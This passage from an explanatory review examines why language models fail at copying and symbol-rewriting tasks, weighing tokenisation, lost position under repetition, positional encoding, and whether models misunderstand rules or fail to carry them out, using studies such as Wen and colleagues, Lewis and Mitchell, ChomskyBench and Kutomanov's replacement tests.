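The critics are right that this unreliability limits what people can use a model for. But a system that reasons correctly on most attempts and fails unpredictably on the rest is still reasoning some of the time, so the limitation doesn't support the original argument. Unreliability also matters less in practice when answers are easy to check. It matters very little for A::B, because anyone who doubts a model's answer can check it with a short program.

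## Do models still fail when every symbol is a separate token?

Models still fail when every symbol is a separate token, at least on long, repetitive strings. This is evidence against tokenisation as the only cause. If models failed only because tokens hide the letters, giving each symbol its own token should eliminate the mistakes. The other explanations are consistent with these failures, since a model can lose track of the steps in a long procedure or drift towards familiar text whatever the symbols are.

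Copying is a good test because a model asked to repeat a string exactly has no rule to misunderstand. Nearly every rewriting puzzle also requires copying, since the solver must carry over every symbol that the rules don't change.

### Strings of two one-token symbols

In June 2026, Haodong Wen and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested how well GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus copy strings. They published the results the next month as *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. The researchers built each string from two symbols, chosen so that each model's tokeniser would treat each symbol as a single token. In one test the symbols were a and b, each with a space in front. In another they were 0 and 1 for Gemini and Qwen, and 000 and 111 for the other three models.

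The study used three ways of generating strings:

- In uniform strings, each symbol is the result of a fair coin toss.
- In imbalanced strings, one symbol is usually more common than the other. The large models got strings that were 95% a's, with an average of 19 a's before each b.
- Recursive-flip strings grow by repetition. The generator writes the string so far, then a random symbol, then the string so far again. Starting from 0, this might give 010, then 0100010, then 010001010100010.

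The researchers gave the large models only imbalanced and recursive-flip strings to copy, and used uniform strings only with small models that they trained themselves. There were 50 strings in each of five length ranges, from 128–255 symbols up to 2,048–4,095, all far below the models' input limits. Every model failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%.

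Gemini ran at its low thinking setting, DeepSeek and Qwen ran with thinking off, and GPT-5.5 ran at its default. Newer models have replaced all five, so these scores are a poor guide to GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

The fall with length is weak evidence about the cause, because even rare slips add up over thousands of symbols. Wen and colleagues also ran a more informative experiment that kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied only the repetition. They repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols to fill the string, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability. With blocks of four, about 92% of the blocks stay intact when the chance of flipping is 2%, but only 32% when it is 25%.

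GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus copied the more irregular strings better at every block length. Every string used the same two letters, so hidden spelling can't explain the difference.

A preference for probable text might explain the lower scores on the regular strings, but only if it grew much stronger as the pattern became more regular. A model with this preference could overlook an odd symbol in a regular pattern, much as GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own". But the irregular strings have about 250 odd symbols and the regular ones about 20, so a model with the same chance of overlooking each one would do worse on the irregular strings. The scores can't rule out a preference that strengthens with regularity, because they show only whether the whole copy was right, not whether a model changed one symbol or skipped a block.

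### Converting a list, and practising the task

The five models also failed on a more practical task. They received 200 to 500 comma-separated readings from a simulated physical signal, such as a pendulum or a train of pulses, and had to return them as a Python list. The score depended only on the numbers, so a missing bracket didn't matter.

The readings repeated exactly in a cycle of 2 to 10 values. A model that had picked up the cycle could produce the right values indefinitely, so the hard part was probably stopping at the right one. The task is weaker evidence about tokenisation than the two-symbol strings, because a reading like 1.55 usually takes several tokens.

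Frontier models also make errors when copying passages from contracts. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* reports that the best frontier model it tested on this task, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reproduced only 56.03% of the passages exactly. Models sometimes replaced the right token with a plausible one and sometimes continued past the end of the passage.

Too little training on the task could also explain the failures, so Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 200,000 examples of imbalanced strings, each up to about 1,000 symbols long. The model still failed to copy reliably.

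### How a model can lose its place

A solver can copy a string by position, for example by taking the seventh symbol of the original as the seventh symbol of the copy. It can also copy by context, finding an earlier stretch that resembles what it has just written and then writing the symbol that followed it. Transformers readily learn to copy by context, using attention heads called induction heads.

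Suppose a model is copying the string a a b a a a b b and looks for the last three symbols it wrote to find what comes next. After three correct symbols, the copy reads "a a b". That sequence appears twice in the original, followed by a at the start and by b near the end. If the model picks the later one, it writes b and stops, leaving the copy as "a a b b", with four symbols missing.

The model can also make the opposite mistake. If it has written "a a b a a a b" and then matches the first "a a b", it writes the middle of the string again. If it chooses correctly the next time, the result is "a a b a a a b a a a b b", four symbols too long. In both cases, every symbol the model wrote follows a matching stretch, such as "a a b", somewhere in the original.

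A longer stretch would settle this case, and in random text a fairly short one is enough. There are nearly 12 million possible five-letter sequences, so a given one has less than a one in 10,000 chance of recurring in a random string of 1,000 letters. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy extremely long strings. That proof relies on matching context and assumes that no short sequence occurs twice, as *Copying Under Repetition* points out.

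Wen and colleagues conjecture that large models mix the two methods, but their direct evidence comes from small models. Small models trained only on uniform strings copied such strings perfectly but did badly on imbalanced ones, as expected if they had learned to match context. The researchers also found that, in a two-layer model trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, some attention went to the markers around the string, which can show position, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. On one string that the model copied wrongly, its last layer attended to the correct symbol and also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. On strings longer than any in training, the attention to the markers became fragmented.

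Frontier models do worse as length and repetition increase, but this is only indirect evidence. If the conjecture is right, they should find it hard to write out solutions to A::B, the puzzle with facing # signs. Each line of a reduction repeats most of the line above, so the stretch the model has just written may also occur in several earlier lines. Numbering the symbols, as one prize-winning prompt did, should help because it gives identical symbols in the same line different surroundings.

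### Positional encoding and the distance to the source

Attention compares tokens by their content, so a model needs a separate way to represent each token's position, called positional encoding. Most leading models use a version called RoPE, which rotates the numbers that represent a token by an angle that depends on its position. When the model compares two tokens, the difference between their angles reflects the distance between them. This makes it easy to learn a rule like "look five tokens back".

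To copy a string by position, a model has to look back a distance that depends on the string's length. If three marker tokens separate the original from the copy, the next symbol to copy is always 12 tokens before the current token for a 10-symbol string, and 1,002 tokens before it for a 1,000-symbol string. The model therefore has to work out the string's length before it can locate the next symbol.

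Wen and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer using RoPE, or any other encoding based only on distance, can't do this for every string of up to five symbols, even when the alphabet has only two symbols. They also proved that two layers with RoPE are enough for much longer strings. Frontier models have many more layers, so their design does not force them to fail. They seem to fail because training leads them to an easier method that usually works.

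The proposed remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column. A line break starts a new row and sets the column back to zero. For the string "a b b a", the layout is:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input | : | a | b | b | a |
| Row 1 | Output | : | a | b | ? | |

After the model writes the b in column 3, the next symbol to copy is one row up and one column to the right. The same offset applies at every step, however long the string is. One-layer models with 2D-RoPE that were trained on strings of up to 100 symbols perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times as long.

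Wen and colleagues then trained ordinary language models with each encoding and fine-tuned them on imbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table gives the percentage of new imbalanced strings that each model copied exactly. The "alternating" model used RoPE and 2D-RoPE in alternate layers.

| Model | 1K symbols | 2K symbols | 4K symbols | 8K symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730M parameters, RoPE | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
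| 730M parameters, 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |
| 1.4B parameters, RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4B parameters, alternating | 100.0 | 73.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| 1.4B parameters, 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

The RoPE models copied almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on, so the new encoding mainly helps with longer strings. More general training did little to make up for RoPE's weakness on those strings. The 730-million-parameter models in the table were trained on 100 billion tokens before fine-tuning, and the RoPE one scored 29.2% at 2K symbols, compared with 11.0% for a RoPE model of the same size trained on 15 billion. The new encoding didn't seem to harm other abilities. The largest 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8% on common-sense tests, against 45.9% for its RoPE counterpart.

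These models are tiny by current standards, and the method depends on a line break between the original and the copy, though a variant that learns its own rows and columns also worked with a different separator. Rewriting is also harder than plain copying because when a pair vanishes in A::B, everything after it moves two columns left, so the symbol to copy is no longer in the expected column. The shift is small and the model could learn to allow for it, but the experiments didn't test this.

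### Long runs of one character

A run of identical letters is the extreme case, because every stretch looks like every other. *Copying Under Repetition*, by Anxin Guo and colleagues, found that frontier models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on such runs. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 with thinking off wrote 79,984 characters. Its 20,000-token limit would allow 80,000 characters at four letters per token, so it probably stopped only because it reached the limit. It stopped too early on a run of 300 i's. It gave 112 empty answers to the 500 repetitive strings and none to the 250 random ones.

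The letters in these strings are not separate tokens. One of OpenAI's tokenisers turns 300 b's into 75 copies of "bbbb", and 302 b's into the same 75 copies followed by "bb". To produce 300 b's, though, the model only has to write "bbbb" 75 times and stop, which doesn't require any information about the letters inside each token.

Models copy random letters well, even though these also get merged into tokens. Yet copying can fail when each letter is a separate token, as it did with Wen and colleagues' a's and b's.

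Even if a model attends to the right position, it still has to determine when to stop. Attention returns a weighted average of what the tokens contain, so if the tokens are all the same, the average is the same wherever the model attends. Guo and colleagues therefore used an encoding that also rotates the content that attention returns, so that the result depends on the distance from a marker at the start of the string or the copy. The rotations repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps, so their combination doesn't repeat until 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 steps.

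A small two-layer model with these clocks was trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters. It copied 98.0% of random strings and 99.8% of single-letter strings between 2,008 and 5,000 letters long, but at 5,008 letters its accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%. Accuracy collapsed just where the clocks start to repeat, which is strong evidence that the model was using them to track its position in the string.

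When the researchers applied the same clocks only to the comparison between tokens, the model failed on every string of 2,000 letters. On strings of one repeated letter, it predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end. A six-layer model with ordinary RoPE scored 97% on random strings near 2,000 letters but only 26% on repeated-letter strings, with large differences between training runs. All these tests gave the model the correct text up to each point, so they were easier than real copying, where an early mistake can affect later predictions.

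Rounding may also contribute. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same small amount over and over eventually stops changing the total. Guo and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about rounding, some simpler positional encodings make a model lose track of a long enough run, however wide the network is, but their proof doesn't cover RoPE. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proved that some different inputs leave a transformer in almost the same final state, and found that low precision makes this worse. Models also often fail to repeat a single word on request, which Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, link to "attention sinks", the tendency of models to give the first token in a text far more attention than the rest. These explanations could all be partly right.

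Models also miscount items that are already separate. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested more than 100 versions of models on counting items in lists like "a, a, a". Every model could count reliably only up to a limit far below the length of text it could accept. For several models, changing the letter or separator moved the limit, sometimes with little change in the number of tokens. Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions, but their limits were only slightly higher or even lower.

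### What hidden letters can still explain

These results show that tokenisation is not the whole cause, but not that it is harmless. The copying failures appear in strings of hundreds or thousands of symbols, so they can't explain why a model that spells a short word correctly fails to insert a letter into it, or why giving models bytes instead of tokens helped so much on the CUTE test. The fact that tokens hide individual letters is still a good explanation for failures on single-word puzzles, but failures on long strings of A's and B's are better explained by the model losing its place.

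Reasoning also seems to help with one problem more than the other. Writing out a word's letters avoids the tokeniser problem, but writing out a long repetitive string gives the model more repetitive text in which to lose its place. The reasoning models Dai and Fan tested gained little.

A direct test would give one frontier-size model a single rule, such as "replace every a with o", and strings of about 1,000 letters. Half the strings would have a space before each letter, which makes every letter a separate token, and the other half would have no spaces, so the tokeniser could merge letters. Each half would include both random and repetitive strings. Adding spaces increases the number of tokens, so the test would also need some shorter spaced strings with as many tokens as the unspaced ones.

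If the errors occur only because tokens hide individual letters, the model should get every spaced string right, including the repetitive ones. If the model mainly loses track of its position in the string, its errors should increase with repetition and depend much less on the spaces. Recording where each copy first goes wrong would also help, because a single changed symbol points to a different fault from a skipped or repeated block. Researchers could run these tests on the strongest current models, with both low and high thinking, for the price of the queries. Testing whether positional encoding causes the errors at that scale would cost far more, because someone would have to train two large models that differ only in their encoding.

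## Do models misunderstand the rule or fail to carry it out?

Copying involves no rule that a model could misunderstand, but in most other puzzles a wrong answer could mean that the model had the wrong rule or that it misapplied the right one. Misapplying a rule is much weaker evidence against reasoning than failing to understand it.

When the prompt states the rule, most of the evidence suggests that models understand it but make mistakes carrying it out, though some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. When models have to infer the rule from an example, it is hard to tell whether they misunderstood the rule or failed to carry it out, and researchers have argued about one such puzzle since 2022.

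### One analogy in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed the letter-string analogy puzzle as a small, idealised setting for studying how people make analogies. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter in the example moved one place forward in the alphabet. The rule "replace the last letter with e" also fits the example and gives i j k e, so strictly speaking the puzzle has no single correct answer.

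A shuffled alphabet keeps the rule but changes the letter order the solver needs to know. Most of the studies below use the order "x y l k w b f z t n j r q a ...".

If x y l k becomes x y l w, what does t n j r become? In this puzzle's reordered alphabet, w comes right after k, so the last letter has moved one place forward. The letter after r is q, so the answer is t n j q. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would write t n j s. In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, so x y l k becomes x y l b and t n j r becomes t n j a. Researchers call these versions interval one and interval two.

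A solver has to find k and w in the new alphabet, work out how far apart they are, find r, and move the same distance. A mistake in the first two steps produces the wrong rule, while a mistake in the last two produces a wrong answer from the right rule.

### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings in the ordinary alphabet and grids of digits modelled on a well-known intelligence test. The letter strings tested six changes: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, replacing the first letter with the previous one, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter that breaks the sequence, and sorting. GPT-3 beat the average of 57 university students on most types of problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that it had "a very general capacity" to find patterns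 and extend them without training on the task.

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen such puzzles in training, since ChatGPT could produce examples on request. They introduced the shuffled alphabet and the interval of two. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six puzzle types. It did about as well as before only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, two tasks whose answers use only letters already in the string. But sorting depends on the new letter order, so GPT-3 could make some use of the alphabet in the prompt.

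Webb, who led the original study, had expected people to find the changed problems much harder too. But the 121 students Hodel and West tested were about as accurate on the changed problems as on the original ones. This result may depend on who takes the test, because people Webb and colleagues later recruited online did significantly worse at interval two than at interval one.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) later ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from symbols that aren't letters. They gave the problems to more than 250 people and three OpenAI models. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right and GPT-4 got 45.2%. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant as the alphabets became less familiar, while the models' accuracy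 fell, most of all with symbols. The hardest problems combined three complications, such as a longer target string or a reversed order. People got 26.0% of those right and GPT-4 got 19.5%, and the choice of alphabet made little difference to either.

Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could read the new alphabets by asking for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. It named the previous one correctly 97% of the time when the letters involved had moved, and every time with symbols. The simplest problems only use steps between adjacent letters, so GPT-4 seemed to have the facts it needed to solve them, but it still failed more than half. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked the robust abstract reasoning that people use in analogies.

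However, the check is easier than it looks. To name the letter after k, a model can find k in the prompt and copy whatever follows, which transformers readily learn to do. In the analogy, k turns into w, and the model has to recognise that the two are neighbours. A model could therefore do well on the check but poorly on the analogy.

The wrong answers give a more direct view of what happened. Lewis and Mitchell sorted about 160 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 184 from people by hand:

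| Type of wrong answer | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows another rule that fits the example | 38.6% | 22.0% |
| Follows a rule that doesn't fit the example | 14.7% | 32.7% |
| Related to the target string, but follows no clear rule | 34.2% | 42.7% |
| Unrelated to the target string | 12.5% | 2.7% |

The top row contains answers like i j k e, which are wrong only by the answer key. The errors in the second row, such as adding two letters instead of one or using the ordinary alphabet, are the best evidence of misunderstanding. GPT-4 made them about twice as often as people did. But the largest group of GPT-4's errors followed no rule that Lewis and Mitchell could identify, so they could have come from misunderstanding the rule or from failing to carry it out.

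### Counting as the explanation

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models failed because they had trouble counting. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter to its position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at keeping count of positions in a list. To test this, they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The prompt did not mention code or positions.

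One of the problems was to find what k w b f becomes if q a h v becomes q a h m. GPT-4 wrote a few lines of Python to look up each letter's position. Counting from zero, as Python does, q a h v is 12, 13, 14, 15 and q a h m is 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 noted that only the last letter had changed, moving two places. It then looked up f at position 6, moved to position 8, and correctly answered k w b t.

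With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Webb and colleagues' error counts imply that it solved 70 of 120 problems, or 58%. In the journal version (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025), GPT-4 scored 21.7% when it had to answer immediately. The model with the code tool scored 22.5% when told not to use it, so the higher score came from using code. A chain of thought without code helped somewhat, but less than code did.

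In the journal version, GPT-4 also gave the correct distance between two letters in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time. The distances ranged from two places back to two places forward, so someone who knew the range would do better by guessing. The failure may not be purely one of counting, since a model might also misread the question.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzle doesn't require counting. A solver only needs to identify the next and previous letters in the puzzle's alphabet, and they had shown that GPT-4 could do both. They also thought converting letters to numbers went against the spirit of the puzzle, because it turns a strange problem into a familiar one about sequences like 5, 6, 7, 8. Webb and colleagues accepted that the code did this but pointed out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by redescribing them, and that GPT-4 produced this redescription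 without a hint.

In the code experiment, GPT-4 could usually find the intended rule for several types of problem once it had the letters' positions, so a general inability to see analogies can't explain its low score. But difficulty with counting is a poor explanation for failures at interval one, where the solver needs only the neighbouring letter. The results don't show whether GPT-4 could have found the rule from the letters alone.

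One group of errors shows how a failure of execution can lead to a failure of understanding. When a sequence had to be extended by a letter two places after its last, GPT-4, which could run code, got nine out of ten problems wrong. In those nine, it assumed an interval of one instead of running code to measure it, then correctly extended the new string by one place. GPT-4 misunderstood the rule because it skipped a measurement it could have made, which the answers alone wouldn't reveal.

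The marking also hides some successes. GPT-4 with code was marked wrong on all 20 problems about correcting a sequence, but 16 of its answers followed another rule that fitted the example. Sorting problems have the same ambiguity. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the solver may conclude that the rule is to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j, but only the sorted answer is marked correct.

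### Reasoning models on the same problems

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave Webb and colleagues' problems to five newer models (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*). Each model answered 100 problems of each type at each interval. The paper does not mention giving any model a code tool.

| Model | Interval one | Interval two | Weakest type at interval two |
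|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% | Extending a sequence, 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% | Correcting a sequence, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% | Sorting, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% | Correcting a sequence, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% | Correcting a sequence, 7% |

At interval two, four of the five models scored higher than the people in Webb and colleagues' study, who got 51.5% right. GPT-5.4 made 21 mistakes in 1,200 problems. Even at its low effort setting, it scored 89.33% at interval one, far above GPT-4's 21.7% across both intervals. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4, and its current models can probably handle the shuffled alphabet too.

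The marking partly explains the other models' low scores. Long and colleagues counted only the intended answer as right, but GPT-4 often found a different valid rule, most often in problems that involved correcting a sequence. Without these problems, Kimi-K3's score at interval two would be about 93% instead of 85%, and Qwen's would be about 75% instead of 63%. Long and colleagues did not check how many wrong answers followed another valid rule. GPT-5.4 gave the intended answer to 98% of the sequence-correction problems at interval one, so a model can learn which rule people prefer.

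GLM-5.3 seems to understand the rule but fail to carry it out. Its score halved from interval one to interval two, although moving two places is the same idea as moving one. It was also the slowest model at interval one, taking about 64 seconds a problem compared with 11 for GPT-5.4, so extra time didn't help it much.

These results have a serious weakness because the test uses a single shuffled alphabet, which Hodel and West put online in 2023. Newer models may have trained on it, so it can't be relied on to be unfamiliar to them. Webb and colleagues checked for this problem with GPT-4 by making up a second alphabet, and got nearly the same results. Repeating that check with GPT-5.4 would take little effort.

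### Stated rules on ChomskyBench

When a task states the rule, the model doesn't have to work it out. ChomskyBench, the test in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, has 115 such tasks. In many of them, the model must act as a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. Transition rules specify what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol in front of it.

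The tasks follow the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1956 classification, which ranks sets of strings by how much memory a machine needs to recognise them. The lowest level needs a fixed amount of memory, however long the string is. The next needs a stack, like the list of open brackets a solver keeps track of in a long formula. The third needs memory as long as the string, and the highest needs unlimited memory.

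The researchers tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o3 did best, getting every part of the answer right on 27.8% of the tasks. The open-weight Qwen3-235B scored 23.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 20.9% and GPT-5 scored 20.0%. Most tasks require several values, and o3 got 56.3% of the individual values right on average.

All of these models are now out of date, and the main results come from a single answer to each task. With 115 tasks, the margin of error on o3's score is about eight percentage points either way, so the ranking of the top few models is unreliable. GPT-5 got 6.9% of the easier stack tasks right and 21.7% of the tasks at the top level, which doesn't fit the researchers' description of accuracy falling steadily up the hierarchy.

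At least one task was also unclear. In the paper's example, the model must run a machine on the string "abba" and report the number of steps, the final state and the number of symbols marked. Two of the machine's transition rules are for reading an "a" in state q1. Under one, the machine keeps moving right, and under the other, it marks the letter and turns back. Notes beside the rules suggest that the second applies at the end of the string, and a comment in the checking program reads "context will determine which applies". A model could therefore fail this task without misapplying any rule. Two teams had built the tasks and checking programs separately and compared the results, but this method misses any ambiguity that both teams resolve the same way.

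To find out why models failed, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.1 read wrong answers from seven models and rate them from 1 to 5. Ratings for understanding terms such as "state" and "transition" ranged from 3.65 to 4.38. Ratings for applying the transition rules were lower for every model, from 2.96 to 3.98. GPT-4o, for example, got 4.09 for terms and 3.21 for rules. The researchers conclude that models understand the task but fail to carry it out.

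These ratings are weak evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the models tested and got only 12.5% of the tasks right, so it may have missed some wrong steps. More importantly, it rated only wrong answers. Wrong answers to such tasks normally have correct terms and a mistake in the rules, so the second rating would be lower almost regardless of the cause. A model that misread a transition rule would also lose marks for how it applied the rule, so the ratings don't separate misunderstandings from slips.

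The same paper has better evidence from an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.1 tried each task 32 times. It solved 39.1% of the tasks at least once, about three times its score on a single try. Each doubling of tries added roughly five percentage points, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers estimate that reaching 90% would take more than 10,000 tries per task and a perfect checker to pick out the right answers.

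A model that sometimes reports the right number of steps, final state and number of marks has probably understood that machine's rules, since few of these combinations are easy to guess. But when the researchers took the most common of the model's 32 answers, the score was only 17.4%. For more than half of the tasks it could solve, then, the model gave some wrong answer at least as often as the right one. Scattered slips would produce many different wrong answers, so the right one would often be the most common. Repeated wrong answers suggest either that the model usually misread the rules or that it kept slipping at the same difficult step.

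Longer reasoning in a single answer had mixed effects. With thinking mode on, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 5.8% to 20.8% at the lowest level of the hierarchy but dropped from 9.1% to 3.6% on tasks that need memory as long as the string. Its overall score rose only slightly, from 12.5% to 13.9%.

### Three ways to get a word replacement wrong

Simpler rules make it easier to see what went wrong. Hennadii Kutomanov, an independent researcher, asks models to copy a text of random words while replacing some of them. *Instruction Capacity* explains that each rule swaps one word for another without affecting the other rules, so adding a rule makes the task longer but no part of it harder to understand. Each word to be replaced is a single token, so it doesn't matter that tokens hide spelling. The text has no meaning, which removes most of the influence of familiar phrases.

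The follow-up study, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (November 2026), separates three kinds of error. Suppose the rules are "river becomes lamp" and "stone becomes chair", and the text is "river apple stone cloud river moon".

| Answer | Error |
|---|---|
| lamp apple chair cloud lamp moon | None |
| lamp apple lamp cloud lamp moon | Wrong replacement: stone became lamp |
| lamp chair chair cloud lamp moon | Misfire: apple became chair, but no rule covers apple |
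| lamp apple chair moon | Lost place: the model skipped "cloud river" |

Kutomanov's program lines up the model's answer with the correct one so that as many words as possible match. Comparing the last answer word by word would instead count "moon" as a faulty copy of "cloud". In the last row, the program finds four matched words and two missing ones, so the model kept its place for four words out of six, or 67%. The program judges replacements and misfires only on matched words.

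The first study counted nearly all failed replacements together. When Kutomanov lined up the answers of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, at most 16% of those failures were wrong replacements. Most of the rest occurred because the model lost its place or the old checker couldn't match the lines. Where GPT-4o mini kept its place, it made 94.6% of the replacements correctly and changed 0.66% of the words it should have left alone. Many more words should have been left alone than replaced, so the unneeded changes slightly outnumbered the wrong replacements.

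This is good evidence that GPT-4o mini understood the rules. The lost words are also concentrated in very long or heavily loaded tasks, where the model might skip a passage, stop early, or repeat one line hundreds of times. These are failures to carry out a rule like "river becomes lamp" rather than to understand it.

Kutomanov tested seven models, most of them small and none among the current leaders. In the next table, "capacity" is the number of rules at which a model gets only half of the replacements right. The other columns show the factor by which the odds of each error change when the text goes from containing very few words that need replacing to containing only such words. A value below 1 means the error becomes rarer.

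| Model | Capacity in rules | Losing the place | Wrong replacement | Misfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 | × 160 million | × 5.6 | × 19 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 | × 28 million | × 69 | × 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 | × 5.7 trillion | × 1.2 | × 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 | × 150 billion | × 0.013 | × 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 | × 13 billion | × 3.3 | × 17,479 |
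| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 | × 100 | × 0.16 | × 325 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 | × 16,861 | × 1.0 | × 1,933 |

Kutomanov got the enormous numbers by fitting curves to the data, and tests of this size can't measure odds of one in a trillion directly. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the margin of error runs from 21 million to a quadrillion. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. All seven models lose their place more easily when they have more words to replace.

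That would make sense if models copy by matching context. A replaced word no longer matches the original, and when every word needs replacing, no word in the answer matches. Kutomanov leaves the mechanism to later work.

Wrong replacements, by contrast, became much more common as density increased in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni but rarer in both Gemini models, perhaps because a model that replaces every word doesn't have to decide which ones to leave alone. The capacities don't follow the models' ages either. GPT-4o mini, the oldest model, has the highest capacity, so capacity seems to measure something other than general ability.

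In all seven models, correct replacements became rarer as the answer went on, even though the rules stayed the same. A model that had misread a rule should get it wrong from the start. The decline fits trouble applying the rules consistently through a long answer much better than a misunderstanding of them.

Misfires are harder to classify because a model might change "apple" by accident, or it might not treat "leave everything else alone" as part of the task. The study cites a 2026 code-repair experiment by Zhu and others in which a single instruction to preserve the original code cut unnecessary edits by about a third. The models were evidently able to leave more of the code alone when asked, so some unwanted changes are closer to a misunderstanding of the request than to a slip, even when the model has the rule right.

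### Is "understood but not carried out" a real distinction?

It can be hard to test whether a model understood a rule but failed to carry it out. An explanation of the rule may not be enough evidence of understanding on its own, because a model can recite a procedure it can't follow.

A model's explanation is especially weak evidence that it understands the rule when the prompt states the rule, since the model can repeat or paraphrase what it has just read. The explanation is stronger evidence when the model had to infer the rule. Webb and colleagues report that every correct answer from GPT-4 with code came with an accurate explanation, but those answers already showed that the model had the rule. Wrong answers with correct explanations are more useful, because they suggest that the model understood the rule but failed to carry it out. Many of GPT-4's wrong answers instead came with an explanation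 of a different valid rule, and the answers followed that rule.

A correct program is better evidence of understanding the rule than an explanation, because a computer can run the program on strings the model has never seen. This was the case with A::B.

A model can also show understanding by recognising a right answer that it couldn't find. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), a test of word and general-knowledge puzzles, includes 69 that DeepSeek-R1 never solved but OpenAI's o1 did. The researchers showed R1 one right and one wrong answer to each, and it picked the right one 66 times (95.65%). Guessing would be right about half the time. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, picked the right one 75.36% of the time.

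R1 must have understood most of these puzzles well enough to judge an answer, although a right answer may sometimes have looked more plausible for other reasons. The method works less well for symbol-rewriting puzzles. Word puzzles are hard because the solver has to search for a word, but checking a suggested word is quick. Checking the result of a long rewrite usually means redoing it, so a model that can't carry out the procedure can't check the result either.

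The best evidence that a model understands a rule but fails to carry it out is its success under easier conditions. If it applies the rule correctly to short strings of unfamiliar symbols, and its errors increase with length or density, this explanation predicts where the next error will occur. Kutomanov's results have this form, but the ChomskyBench ratings don't, because they would look much the same whether the model misunderstood the rule or failed to carry it out.

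If a model fails on long strings but writes a program that handles them correctly, it is hard to argue that it learned the wrong rule, because the program contains the right one. Without such a program, the distinction is less clear. The rule covers strings of every length, so a model that fails on long ones could have learned a different rule that works only on short ones.

### Separating the two on current models

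A direct test would use a rule for which each likely misreading gives a different answer. Take the rule "replace every p with q and every q with p, all at the same time, but leave the last symbol unchanged", and the string p q p q:

| How the model reads the rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| As stated | q p q q |
| Applies the two replacements in turn | p p p q |
| Forgets the exception | q p q p |
| Leaves the first symbol unchanged instead | p p q p |

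Researchers would give a frontier model this rule and set it three tasks in separate conversations. In the first, the model would write a program to apply the rule, and a computer would run it. In the second, the model would be given strings with one symbol in brackets and state what that symbol becomes. In the third, it would rewrite whole strings of 4, 100 and 1,000 symbols by itself. Spaces between the symbols would keep each one a separate token, and the brackets would mark the symbol so that the model didn't have to count to find it.

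If the model misunderstands the rule, the same misreading should appear in all three tasks, even with four symbols and on repeated attempts. If it only fails to carry the rule out, the program, the bracketed symbols and the short strings should be right, and errors should appear in the long strings at places that no misreading predicts. The model might also write a correct program but get the bracketed symbols wrong in a consistent way. It would then be able to write the rule down but not use it, which none of the studies above could have detected.

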